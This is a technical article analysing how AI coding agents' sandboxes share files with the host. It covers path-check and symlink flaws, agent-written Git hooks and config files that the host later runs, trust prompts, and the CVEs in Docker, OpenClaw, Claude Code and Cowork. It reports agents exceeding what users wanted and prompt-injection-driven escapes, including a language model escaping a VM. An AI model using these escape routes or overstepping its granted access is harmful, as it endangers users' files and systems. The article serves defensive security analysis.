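A file picker is the dialog in which a user chooses a file to open. For a sandboxed app on macOS, the operating system displays this dialog from a separate process, and the app gains access only to what the user selects.

Flatpak, a system for running Linux desktop apps in sandboxes, does something similar through portals, which are programs outside the sandbox that carry out an app's requests. If the user picks a file that the app can't already reach, a portal makes that file available through a small file system of its own. This portal is also a file server, but it serves only what the user has chosen.

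With a file picker, Ana grants access by choosing the file, so she doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt. The app also doesn't propose a path for the system to check. An agent misled by hidden instructions could open the dialog and give Ana a false reason to select her tax return, but it could not select it for her.

Granting access one file at a time works well when a task involves one contract or a few photographs. Building a website may involve thousands of files, and nobody would pick them individually. Both systems therefore let the user choose a whole folder, which gives the app roughly the same access as a mount would. Cowork's users also grant access by choosing a folder, so they get little of the benefit of file-by-file access.

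### File tools that run on the host

Many agents reach files through tools, which are functions the model can call to read a file, list a directory or save a change. If the tools run on the host, they act as a broker. A widely known example is the filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to tools. The user gives the server a list of allowed directories, and the server is supposed to refuse requests for anything outside them.

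Cowork's host-side file tools are another such broker. According to Anthropic, they still work if the virtual machine fails to start, but shell commands fail.

But Cowork's virtual machine can also reach files through its own share. The agent in the SharedRoot escape used that share, so the checks on the host's file tools did not apply. A broker can control access only if the sandbox has no other route to the same files.

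### Two flaws in the MCP filesystem server

In July 2025, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate was credited with finding two flaws in how the MCP filesystem server checked whether a path was allowed.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes the first flaw. The server accepted any path whose text began with the path of an allowed directory. If Ana had allowed `/home/ana/site`, the server would also have accepted `/home/ana/site-accounts`, which begins with the same characters. The flaw exposed only directories whose paths matched in this way, so the damage depended on how the user had named them.

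GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) reports a second, broader flaw, in which symbolic links inside an allowed directory could give access to files outside it. Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the flaw could also let an attacker run code and gain further rights.

Both flaws have a severity score of 7.3, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025). Version 2025.7.1 fixed them.

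Neither mistake was unusual, as Samba's trouble with links and Multipass's faulty path check show. The MCP server is a reference implementation, meant for other developers to learn from. Some may have copied the faulty check into their own tools, where the update would not have fixed it.

### OpenClaw's file bridge

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's computer or a server. It can execute commands in sandboxes managed by OpenShell, a program from Nvidia. OpenClaw's *OpenShell* explains that in the default mode, OpenClaw copies the local workspace into the sandbox before each command and copies the results back afterwards. The agent's file tools use a broker called a bridge, a host program that reads or changes the local workspace on the agent's behalf.

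The bridge had two check-then-use races involving symbolic links. CVE-2026-44112 could make the bridge write outside the workspace, and CVE-2026-44113 could make it read outside the workspace. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Claw Chain’ OpenClaw Flaws Allow Sandbox Escape, Backdoor Delivery*, the security firm Cyera reported them on 22 April 2026, and OpenClaw's maintainers released fixes the next day. To exploit either flaw, an attacker first had to run code in the sandbox, which Cyera said was possible through prompt injection or a malicious plugin.

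Version 2026.4.22 fixed both races. For reads, OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) explains that the bridge now opens the file, without following a link if the system allows this, and then checks the opened file. Holding a handle to the file closes the gap between the check and the read. The bridge also rejects unsafe hard links.

For writes, OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) describes checking the real destination, refusing to write through links, and using write functions that work only below the workspace's top directory. OpenClaw's documentation now emphasises that the bridge rechecks paths before each operation. Rechecking would leave another gap if the bridge then opened the file by name, so the advisory's restrictions on the write itself are more reassuring.

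OpenClaw also filters what passes between the two copies. It never copies symbolic links or sockets in either direction. It excludes Git's own files too, so a repository's stored credentials and history, including any deleted keys, stay on the host.

These rules make some work harder. If the agent creates a Git repository in the default mode, the repository loses its history before the next command. Ana can also lose an edit if she changes a page while a command is running, because the copy that comes back can replace it. OpenClaw makes its own file operations wait for one another, but it doesn't make her text editor wait. OpenClaw's other mode avoids the repeated copying by keeping the working copy in the sandbox, but then her local edits don't reach the agent.

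### Why one flaw scored both 5.3 and 9.6

The published severity scores for OpenClaw's write race range from medium to critical. *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the CVE record, dates the first scores to 6 May and a separate analysis, apparently by NVD, to the next day. On 13 May, VulnCheck, the security company that issued the record, replaced its first scores with much higher ones. All scores in the table use CVSS version 3.1.

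| Assessment in May 2026 | Score | Is the attack difficult? | Does the harm extend beyond the vulnerable component? | Can it seriously disrupt a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 6 May | 5.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Apparently NVD, 7 May | 6.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| VulnCheck, 13 May | 9.6 | No | Yes | Yes |

The CVSS score starts at 5.3. It rises to 6.3 if harm beyond the vulnerable component is counted, to 8.2 if serious disruption is counted as well, and to 9.6 if the attack is also treated as easy. More than half of the increase therefore has nothing to do with how hard the race is to win.

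Counting harm beyond the bridge seems right, because the bridge is meant to protect the rest of the host. Serious disruption is also plausible, since someone who can overwrite files outside the workspace may be able to stop other programs from working.

The rating of the attack as easy is harder to defend, because the flaw is a race condition. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), which explains each rating in plain words, describes an easy attack as having "no weird race conditions or rare setup". VulnCheck may have reasoned that code in a sandbox can keep trying until it succeeds, but its *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) gives the ratings without reasons.

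VulnCheck's score for the same flaw also rose from 6.0 to 8.4 on CVSS 4.0, a newer version of the scale. The scores for the read race rose on the same day, from 5.3 to 7.7 on the older scale and from 6.0 to 8.3 on the newer one, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44113* (2026).

None of these numbers measures how likely an attack is. CVELogic rates the write race as low risk overall, despite its score of 9.6, because a statistical forecast put the chance of exploitation at 0.02%. CISA had recorded no exploitation by 7 May. The answers in the table are more useful than the score for deciding whether to update. If OpenClaw runs on a computer with nothing else on it, harm outside the workspace matters much less than it would on Ana's laptop.

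### Brokers for sockets and passwords

Brokers for other resources can fail in the same ways. The race in Docker's socket relay (CVE-2026-79994, severity score 8.7) let a guest redirect the relay to a socket outside the workspace. Docker disclosed it on 15 September 2026, the same day as the flaw in its virtio-fs server. It is presumably the race that version 0.42.0 also fixed.

A socket can be more dangerous than a file because it connects to a running program. A guest that connects to a socket may be able to use the program's functions as well as read its data, as stack.watch notes. The relay's rights therefore don't limit the damage. If the program runs as root and accepts commands from Ana's account, a relay with only Ana's rights could pass it a request that it would carry out as root.

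Docker's credential proxy also had a flaw, CVE-2026-105570, which Docker disclosed in October. When a user logged in to an online service, the proxy was supposed to hide the resulting tokens from the guest. It decided whether to do so by checking the service's address against a list. This check was case-sensitive, but the software that routed the request ignored case. A request with different capitalisation could therefore reach the service without matching the list, and the tokens could come back to the guest unhidden. VMware's 2008 path error involved the same kind of mismatch.

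### The user as a broker

A program can also pass the decision to the user. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks Anthropic noticed that they were becoming less attentive.

People often cite the 93% figure as a reason to doubt human approval, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions people approve. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 harmful ones. A careful user might refuse those 10 and another 60 that are merely unhelpful. A careless user might approve all 10 and refuse 70 harmless requests because the agent has misunderstood the task. Both approve 93%. Telling them apart requires the approval rate for harmful requests, which Anthropic has not published.

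Anthropic's observation about attention is better evidence against relying on approval prompts, and it fits the high approval rate. If nearly every request is fine, people have little reason to examine the next one closely.

Anthropic then added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write inside the workspace without asking, and blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%.

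Many prompts disappeared because the agent no longer needs permission for actions inside the workspace, including bad edits to the user's own files, so the 84% fall in prompts does not mean that harmful actions fell by the same amount. The sandbox does limit what an unapproved command can reach. Users may also pay more attention to the remaining prompts, since these should concern more unusual actions, but Anthropic has not reported whether they do.

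Neither version asked the user to approve ordinary reads, so the user was not a broker for them. If Ana kept her payment key in the project, Claude Code could read it without prompting her. A prompt before Claude Code sent the key over the network might still protect her, but only if she could tell from the command what it would send.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Watching for trouble may be a better use of their attention than approving each step. Watching works poorly against theft, though, because an interruption can't retrieve a file the agent has already uploaded.

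Claude Code's auto mode hands these approvals to another AI model. According to Anthropic, this model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. Unlike the 93% figure, these rates measure both kinds of mistake. An automated broker is useful because it avoids approval fatigue, but with this many misses the agent still needs a sandbox, as Anthropic acknowledges.

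A file picker makes better use of the user's judgment than a permission prompt does. With a picker, Ana starts from the file she wants to share, rather than having to work out whether anything is wrong with an action the agent proposes.

### Whether the file server's problem goes away

A broker that accepts a path from the sandbox and then opens it has the same problem as a file server. The MCP filesystem server and OpenClaw's bridge show that developers can easily repeat the old mistakes in new code, and in Anthropic's experience, newer, custom parts fail first. Moving file access from virtio-fs to tools on the host is therefore no improvement in itself.

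The problem is smaller when the sandbox doesn't choose the path. With a file picker, the user chooses the file. In gVisor's current design, the Sentry still supplies names, but it starts from a directory handle and the kernel stops it from climbing above that directory. A broker that must accept paths can resolve them without races, as a good file server does, and it has fewer kinds of request to handle correctly if it only reads and replaces whole files.

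A broker can also withhold files that the user never meant to share, which even a perfectly secure mount of the whole folder can't do. This is a strong reason to prefer a broker for an agent that summarises documents or edits a few pages. Programming agents are harder to run through a broker because compilers, test programs and website builders need an ordinary directory that they can search and change. For such programs, Cowork mounts the folder alongside its file tools, and OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox. Ana could use a broker for the contact page, but the agent would still need a mount or a copy to build and test the whole site.

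## Files the agent leaves for the host to run

After an agent edits Ana's website, her own programs use the edited files. Her editor reads the project's settings, Git runs the project's hooks, and a build program follows the project's build file. If the agent writes a harmful command into one of these files, Ana's tools run it on her laptop with her permissions, so the agent doesn't need to escape the virtual machine.

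Stronger isolation does not prevent this. Ana's tools would find the harmful file even if the hypervisor were flawless and the file server served only the shared folder, because the agent had permission to write it. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the security firm Pillar argues that an agent's reach includes everything it can write that the host later trusts. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that they got past the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, they succeeded because a trusted program outside the sandbox used something the agent had written.

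### Files that run during ordinary work

Docker lists the files in a directly mounted project that can run code when a developer does something routine:

| Files | Ordinary purpose | When they can run |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks | Small programs attached to Git, for example to check work before saving it | On a commit, a push or another Git action |
| Build files | Steps for installing libraries and assembling the program | On an install or a build |
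| Editor configuration | Tasks such as starting a test server | When the user opens the project |
| CI configuration | Automatic tests and publishing | On a push |
| Settings for AI agents | Hooks and startup commands for the agent | Automatically, when the user runs the agent |

CI (continuous integration) usually runs on a remote server. A harmful change to the CI setup might not affect Ana's laptop, but the server may hold the password for publishing her website.

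These features are useful because they run automatically. If Ana has a hook that checks for broken links before each commit, she doesn't have to start it by hand, but she also wouldn't notice if the agent replaced it with another program.

A diff, the list of lines that differ between two versions of a project, may not show a change the agent made. Git keeps hooks in the `.git` folder, along with the project's history and Git settings, and a diff does not cover that folder, so Docker tells users to check the hooks separately. Git's ordinary diff also leaves out new files that nobody has added to Git yet, so it could miss a new editor task too.

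A harmful command can also reach the host through the clipboard instead of a file. Programs in Docker's local sandboxes can write text to the host's clipboard, and Docker advises users to check the clipboard's contents before pasting. Since version 0.51.0, this feature works only if the user switches it on.

### Why Git runs programs that a project names

Cloning a repository does not copy its hooks or Git settings, so it is generally safe to clone a stranger's repository and look through its history, according to a security note in Git's documentation. The note warns against running Git in a project whose `.git` folder comes from an untrusted source.

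A direct mount bypasses this protection. Ana created her own `.git` folder, but an agent that can write to it can add hooks and settings that cloning would not have copied.

*Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, a 2017 message to the Git developers' mailing list, describes a similar problem with repositories in shared folders. The least trusted person who can write to such a repository may be able to run commands as the most trusted person who works in it. The message proposed that Git accept a repository's settings only if they are on a list of safe ones, and noted that the Linux tool perf had already stopped reading settings from the user's current folder. Jeff King, another Git developer, pointed out that many of Git's settings can run commands. This would make a list of dangerous settings hard to complete, which is a good reason to list the safe ones instead.

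The question came up again after a security release in 2022. In *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, Stolee (2022) wrote that Git clearly has to withstand malicious data from another computer, but that it was less clear how far Git should protect people from a malicious repository already on their disk. Stolee proposed that Git run only programs approved in the user's or the computer's own settings, or on a list of known tools. Git would no longer have run scripts just because they were in a repository's hooks folder, or programs named only in the repository's settings, though most of those settings exist because projects need different ones. Stolee acknowledged that Git's commitment to backward compatibility might rule out the change.

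Stolee didn't hold Git responsible for the familiar danger of cloning a stranger's project and immediately building it, because the user had ample opportunity to check it first. This is reasonable for a stranger's project, but Ana may have checked her website years ago and built it every day since. She has no reason to check it again unless she remembers that an agent has been working in it.

### Flaws in Docker Sandboxes and Claude Code

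stack.watch describes CVE-2026-121614, in which Docker Sandboxes itself ran certain Git commands on the host without neutralising the repository's settings. An agent with a direct mount could change those settings so that Git later ran a program on the host with the user's rights. This could happen when the user fetched work from a clone-mode sandbox or, from version 0.39.0, when the user published a kit (a package for setting up sandboxes).

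Docker disclosed the flaw on 3 November 2026, with a severity score of 7.1. It affected versions from 0.31.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.50.0. A user who had let one agent work directly on a project, and later switched to clone mode to be safer, would still have been exposed to whatever the earlier agent had left. Deleting the earlier sandbox would not have helped, because the altered settings were in the user's repository.

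Claude Code had a flaw in its handling of worktrees, which are additional working folders for the same Git repository. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) explains that Git could treat the wrong folder as its own records. An attacker could then overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox. To exploit this reliably, the attacker needed the user to clone a malicious repository containing hidden instructions and run Claude Code on it. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7 and affected versions from 2.1.38 until the fix in 2.1.163.

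Other flaws in Claude Code did not require the agent to write anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of project files taking effect before the user agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review a colleague's proposed change, and the repository contains a settings file with a Claude Code hook. Claude Code used to read such settings at startup, so it ran the hook before asking the developer whether to trust the folder.

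INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) rates one such flaw 8.7 for severity and lists version 1.0.111 as fixed. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another involving plugins for Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript libraries. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 1.0.39.

### Reviewing what the agent wrote

Docker advises users to review an agent's files as they would a pull request, a proposed change that a project's owner can usually read on a website before accepting it. With a direct mount, however, the change is already in Ana's working folder. If she opened the project in her editor to read the change, as she normally would, the editor could start a harmful task before she had read anything. She would first have to check the editor's configuration in a program that only displays text.

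Review also becomes less reliable as the agent does more. The developer who had Claude Code move a blog had stopped reading individual changes, and a warning to review everything would probably have made no difference. It is more realistic to check the hooks folder, the Git settings and the few configuration files in Docker's list after every session, even if nobody reads the rest. This would catch a crude attack, but it would be less effective against a harmful line in the middle of a long build script, since that line may look like all the others.

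### Protecting particular files

A sandbox can let the agent write to the project but block changes to the files that run automatically. This sensible precaution would spare the user much of the review, but developers have found it hard to get right.

Before version 2.5, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, did not properly protect a project's Git settings and hooks. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), an agent misled by hidden instructions could change them, and Git would then run the attacker's code outside the sandbox without the user doing anything.

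Claude Code's sandbox on Linux protected one of its settings files, but left another unprotected if that file did not exist when Claude Code started. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* explains that malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file, and Claude Code would run the commands in it with host privileges the next time it started. Version 2.1.2 fixed this. A list of protected files has to include files that do not exist yet, which is easy to forget when the developer's own test project already has them.

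The protection can also interfere with an agent's work. The *December 2025 (version 1.108)* release notes for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, say that it protects sensitive files such as `package.json` from edits by agents. That file lists a JavaScript project's libraries and build commands, so an agent asked to add a library has a legitimate reason to change it.

Even a complete list would not cover the code the agent writes. If Ana asks for a program that shrinks her photographs, she will run it, and protecting folders won't show her whether it does anything else. Daniel Imms, who works on Visual Studio Code, also noted that a malicious repository could consist of hidden instructions in an ordinary text document, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026). A coding agent that Ana runs outside the sandbox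 might later read such a document and follow the instructions.

### Waiting until the user trusts the folder

Anthropic fixed all three reported flaws by having Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading or running a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet.

Visual Studio Code applies the same idea more widely. Its Restricted Mode lets the user read and edit files but disables or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, AI agents, extensions and some of the project's settings, according to the *Workspace Trust* documentation.

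Attackers get past this by persuading people to grant trust. In January 2026 Jamf Threat Labs, a security research team, described malicious repositories that attackers passed off as assignments for job applicants. If an applicant trusted the folder, the editor ran the attacker's task. Imms replied that the trust prompt was the protection against this, and that switching off automatic tasks would still leave people exposed once they trusted a malicious project. Critics answered that people click through such warnings. One critic, who had used the editor for years, said they still did not know exactly what Restricted Mode was.

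A prompt can't protect a user who gives the wrong answer, but developers learn little from the answer if users don't understand the question. The editor's developers have since moved towards the critics' position. In February, Visual Studio Magazine quoted Imms as doubting that the editor would ever open everything in Restricted Mode. GitHub (2026) then announced, among the June releases, that users could browse a new folder safely and trust it later. New folders now open in Restricted Mode by default.

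This is an improvement for repositories from strangers. It does much less about an agent's files, because Ana's trust applies to a whole folder, and she trusted her website folder long before the agent worked in it. That trust also covers every subfolder and lasts until she withdraws it. Restricted Mode disables the editor's own agents, so anyone who wants to use them has to trust the folder first. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, cites research on code that trusted projects can run before the user types a prompt to a coding agent.

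When the agent runs in a separate virtual machine, Ana's better option is to withdraw her trust in the folder on the host and keep editing in Restricted Mode while the agent builds and tests the site in the guest.

### Making host tools ignore a project's settings

The developers of a host tool can also make it ignore whatever the project specifies. Docker did this to fix CVE-2026-121614, then made similar changes elsewhere in the product. In version 0.51.0, it stopped another host command from running programs named in a project's Git configuration. In version 0.53.0, it began running, from a temporary directory, the tools that fetch stored secrets, presumably so that a project could not influence which tool runs.

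This is more dependable than a prompt because the user has no decision to make. The inconvenience is modest, though people who chose a version of such a tool for one project must now choose it for the whole computer. The main weakness is that each fix protects only one command in one product. Ana's copy of Git will still run the hooks and settings in her repository when she commits. Only Git's developers could change that for everyone, and Stolee's proposal shows how much existing work such a change might break.

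### How the type of access changes the risk

The problem is worst with a direct mount, because a harmful file is in the user's real project as soon as the agent saves it. Programs already open on the host may use the file before anyone has looked at it.

If the agent works on a copy, the danger begins when the results come back and depends on what they include. If Ana fetches commits from a clone, she receives no hooks or Git settings, but the commits may contain altered build files, editor tasks and CI configuration. If she copies the agent's whole folder over her own, including `.git`, she brings back the hooks as well. OpenClaw avoids this by not copying Git's files. A broker could also refuse to write to `.git`, but that would have the same problem as any other list of protected files.

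A read-only mount avoids the problem, as long as the host enforces the restriction. But if Ana wants an agent to repair her broken links as well as find them, she has to accept files from it in some form, and should check the CI configuration before she pushes them.

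## Sandboxes with no host folder

If Ana shares no folder, an agent in a virtual machine has no path to the files on her laptop, and no file server has to check its requests. But the agent also can't directly repair her website, which is stored there, so it has to start from scratch or from whatever she sends it.

She can run such a sandbox on her own computer or use one on a provider's servers.

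### An empty sandbox on the user's computer

Docker calls a local sandbox without a workspace "mountless". According to Docker, users have been able to create one since version 0.42.0 by leaving out the workspace path. The agent works in a directory on the virtual machine's own disk. The files there survive when the user stops and restarts the sandbox, but removing it deletes them.

Mountless mode suits tasks that need nothing from the host, such as trying out an unfamiliar code library or writing a new program. Ana could have an agent build a booking form from a written description, then copy out the result. Version 0.42.0, which added the mode, also repaired the virtio-fs server on Macs, so mountless mode didn't help people who couldn't update.

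Users can easily share a folder by accident, because `sbx run` shares the current directory if they name no path. A user who wants no shared folder has to create the sandbox with `sbx create` first and then start it by name. Docker warns that even then the sandbox may have access to other host resources, such as the shared store of agent instructions. A file server presumably still has to serve that store, so a memory error in the server could be a risk. Programs in the sandbox can also use the host's SSH agent by default.

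### A sandbox on someone else's computer

Claude runs code for claude.ai in temporary gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, so an escape would threaten Anthropic's systems and other customers before the user's laptop. Anthropic describes this as a more traditional security problem. Most of the work before launch went into matters such as network configuration and authentication between internal services.

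Docker also rents out cloud sandboxes, which it says have "no path back to the machine" where the user types the commands. The software rejects a workspace path or a request for clone mode instead of ignoring it, so a user can't wrongly believe that a folder is attached.

Cowork's cloud sessions are less separate from the user's computer. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that Anthropic made them the default in July 2026, initially as a beta, while still supporting local sessions. The agent loop and the code Claude writes run on Anthropic's servers, in a sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. If Claude needs a file from the user's computer, it sends a request through the Claude desktop app. The app allows access only to folders the user has connected, and Anthropic says it checks each request against the user's permissions.

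The desktop app is therefore a broker. This improves on the design that allowed SharedRoot, because the cloud sandbox contains no share of the Mac's disk, even for an agent that becomes root. The design still depends on the app to check paths correctly, and brokers have had the same kinds of path-handling bugs as file servers.

A cloud session can also reach more than files. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local MCP servers, the user's browser and "computer use", in which Claude operates programs on the user's screen. These work only while the desktop app is open and connected. If a user allows computer use, Claude may be able to open files far outside the connected folders. Administrators who want cloud sessions to have only the file tools can disable local MCP servers on the computers they manage.

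The move to the cloud also strengthened a network control. In local sessions, an agent with root could presumably interfere with the proxy that rejects an attacker's Anthropic key. In the cloud, all traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and Anthropic says the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass it.

### Firecracker has no shared folders

Amazon developed Firecracker to run its cloud customers' code. Firecracker offers no shared file system, so a guest gets its files from a virtual disk or over a network. Sharing through virtio-fs would have been technically possible. Hajnoczi reported in *Early access virtio-fs for Kata* (March 2019) that another developer had already got it working with Firecracker.

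Firecracker may have left out virtio-fs because of an existing principle that a contributor cited on its issue tracker, that Firecracker "must control all data exchanged between the guest and the host." The contributor was answering a request for vhost-net, which makes networking faster by letting the host's kernel handle a guest's traffic, and added that vhost-net would expose that kernel to more attacks. Virtio-fs would conflict with the same principle because it usually passes the guest's requests to a separate file server. This is an inference, because the discussion was about networking.

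The lack of shared folders is less of a problem for Firecracker's users than it would be for Ana. When a sandbox runs on a cloud server, the user's working files are normally stored elsewhere and have to be sent over a network whether or not the hypervisor supports shared folders.

### What the user gives up

Without a shared folder, somebody has to move the files. Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* describes each transfer as a one-time copy that is not synchronised afterwards. As with other copies, Ana would have to merge any edits she made in the meantime.

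The copies also lose file permissions and empty directories, and downloaded directories omit symbolic links. Omitting the links is inconvenient for some programming projects, but it prevents a malicious sandbox from using them against the host. Uploaded directories also omit links by default, so a forgotten link in `site` would not send Ana's accounts to Docker.

Coding agents can avoid some of the copying by fetching a project from the website that hosts it. According to Anthropic, a cloud session started from Claude Code normally clones the project from GitHub rather than from the user's computer. The agent therefore doesn't have commits that the user hasn't pushed. In some cases, Claude Code uploads the local repository instead.

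Results can also disappear. In a Cowork cloud session, Anthropic saves the files that Claude delivers to the user, but not its leftover working files. Docker's cloud sandboxes expire after an hour by default, and users can extend them to at most 24 hours after creation. When a sandbox expires, Docker stops it if it can be resumed later and otherwise deletes it, unless the user has chosen a different action. Users should check the expiry action before leaving a long task running overnight.

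Previewing the work is riskier in the cloud. A local sandbox can show Ana a draft of her website at an address only her laptop can reach. A cloud sandbox gives the draft a public web address, and Docker tells users to add their own password protection. The public address may not matter for a price list she will publish tomorrow, but it would for a page that displays her customers' orders.

Users also have to trust a cloud provider with their files. An agent that uses a hosted language model already sends the model's provider whatever it reads, but a cloud sandbox can expose more, because an agent doesn't read everything it works on. Suppose Ana has 6,000 photographs to shrink. In a local virtual machine, the agent can write a program to shrink them and read only a short report that it worked. To use a cloud sandbox, she has to upload every photograph. If she runs Claude in Docker's cloud,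 Docker holds her files, in addition to whatever Claude sends to Anthropic.

Anthropic says it does not train Claude on Team and Enterprise customers' data. Customers largely have to trust that this is true and that they are kept separate from one another. However, a provider can fix a flaw in its own servers for everyone at once, whereas published reports disagreed about whether local users had received a fix for SharedRoot.

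Docker charges for computing time in the cloud, and a cloud sandbox can't use the graphics processor in the user's own computer. Some Cowork users can only run tasks in the cloud, because the newer version that combines Cowork with chat has no option to run them locally.

### Counting Docker's flaws

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on how much of the risk comes from the shared folder. Docker's sandboxes allow a rough estimate, because Docker has published flaws in many parts of the product. By 17 November 2026, stack.watch listed these 12:

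| Flaw | What failed | Severity score | Did the attack need a shared folder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-77179 | The virtio-fs server on Macs | 9.4 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-79994 | The socket relay | 8.7 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-103916 | Copying with a shared workspace | 8.4 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-121614 | Git commands on the host | 7.1 | Yes, for an attack by an agent |
| CVE-2026-17106 | Unpacking archives | 7.1 | No |
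| CVE-2026-18171 | A read-only setting | 5.7 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-126329 | Docker's own settings directories | 7.3 | No |
| CVE-2026-105570 | Hiding login tokens | 6.7 | No |
| CVE-2026-105452 | Handling of credentials in requests | 5.9 | No |
| CVE-2026-12039 | Limits on looking up internet names | 5.7 | No |
| CVE-2026-12539 | Blocking of ICMP network messages | 5.1 | No |
| CVE-2026-126330 | Closing a network port | 2.4 | No |

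The first six flaws concern the user's files or workspace, and their scores average 7.7, compared with 5.5 for the other six. The three highest scores are all among the file flaws. If the scores had been assigned at random, that would happen about one time in 11, so the pattern is suggestive but could easily be luck.

Grouping the flaws by whether an attack needed a shared folder is more useful to Ana, since she can decide not to share one. Attacks on five of the 12 flaws needed a shared folder, and those five average 7.9, against 5.7 for the other seven. The archive flaw moves to the group of seven because an attacker only had to control the contents of an archive. Docker fixed it before introducing mountless mode, but a similar flaw would matter a great deal to mountless users because they normally have to copy their results out.

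Only two of the five flaws were in the share itself: CVE-2026-77179 in its file server and CVE-2026-18171 in its access settings. The other three were in programs that used a path or a setting from the shared folder. A flawless file server would not have fixed those three, but removing the folder would have taken away the agent's means of exploiting all five, which is the best argument in this count for sharing nothing.

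These averages are sensitive to individual flaws, though. Removing the port flaw, which scored only 2.4, would raise the average for the six flaws unrelated to the workspace from 5.5 to 6.1. Someone could also reasonably classify CVE-2026-126329 as a file flaw, since it involved directories whose ownership Docker failed to check, although the attacker was another user of the same computer, not an agent in a sandbox. Moving it would widen the gap, with file flaws averaging 7.7 and the rest 5.2.

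Docker's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) and *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) rate two network flaws identically on every CVSS question, but give one a score of 5.7 and the other 5.1. One of the scores is presumably a mistake. Changing the lower one to 5.7 would barely affect the average.

CVSS also gives extra weight to harm outside the vulnerable system. An escape to the host's files usually causes harm of this kind, while Docker rated both network flaws as causing none. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the scale works. A score also measures only how bad an attack could be, not how often anyone attempts it.

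The list is also incomplete. Docker's release notes up to 24 November name no later CVE for the sandboxes, but they omit some CVEs and list some security fixes without a CVE number. In version 0.54.0, for example, Docker stopped specially written host or user names from running commands through the SSH settings it generates, a flaw unrelated to shared folders. The same release fixed a flaw that let a link in the workspace misdirect diagnostic reports. Counting such fixes would add both to the flaws that involve shared folders and to those that don't.

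On 24 November, Docker also fixed a flaw in Docker Engine that let a container make a read-only folder writable while `docker cp` was copying files into it. Docker Engine is a different product, so the flaw is outside this count.

Researchers may have examined file sharing more closely than the rest of the product because it has a long record of escapes, and 12 flaws in one product are too few to correct for that. The count suggests that the shared folder contributed a large part of the serious published flaws in Docker's sandboxes in 2026, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the percentage for Cowork or Kata.

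### Failures that needed no shared folder

A sandbox with no host folder still contains whatever the user sends it, and most have some access to the internet. Network controls therefore matter as much as they do with a shared folder. Two flaws in Docker's network controls became public in June. Its list of approved destinations did not cover domain name (DNS) lookups, so code in a sandbox could send data out by hiding it in the names it looked up. Docker also blocked ICMP, the protocol used by "ping", only when it first created a sandbox's network, so the block was gone after a restart. Version 0.33.0 fixed both flaws.

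CVE-2026-105452, which Docker disclosed in October, resembled the theft of files from Cowork. Docker's proxy adds the user's key to outgoing requests and is supposed to remove any other key the sandbox supplies. But it recognised only certain known values, so malicious code could include an attacker's key. Some services might then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, and any data in it could end up there. As in Cowork, the request went to an approved destination.

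Moving to Docker's cloud would not solve this kind of problem and would also remove one way to limit it. Local sandboxes can restrict which kinds of request an agent sends to a site and which of the site's pages it can reach, while cloud sandboxes can only allow or block the whole site.

The hypervisor and its other devices can also fail. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that in August 2026 a language model escaped from an ordinary virtual machine through components other than file sharing, but did not escape from Firecracker.

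On Windows, a host service passes commands to Cowork's virtual machine. SiliconANGLE reports that Armadin got this service to accept its requests as if they came from Anthropic's own program. The service then failed to check the requests properly, which let Armadin become root in the virtual machine and remove its network limits. Armadin's findings involved neither a shared folder nor an agent trying to get out.

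Anthropic's objection that the attacker already had to be running code on the host is convincing for Ana's files, but less so for a company that monitors its employees' computers, because an intruder could work unobserved inside the virtual machine. Armadin recommended that organisations uninstall Claude Desktop wherever they don't need Cowork, since this also removes the service.

The same objection applies to CVE-2026-7574, a flaw in how Cowork started its virtual machine on Macs. Before using the file that contains the guest's operating system, Cowork checked that the file existed and had the right version label, but not that its contents were genuine. According to Rapid7 (2026), malicious code already running as the Mac's user could alter the file, and Cowork would then run the attacker's code each time it started the virtual machine. Rapid7 confirmed the flaw in versions up to 1.2278.0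 and advises users to install a later one.

Rapid7 lists access to folders shared from the host among the consequences of the attack. The attacker could probably read those folders anyway, but the altered virtual machine would keep its access to them even after the user found and deleted the original malicious program. If Cowork had shared no folders, the attacker's code would still have survived in the virtual machine, but it could not have used shared folders to reach the user's files.
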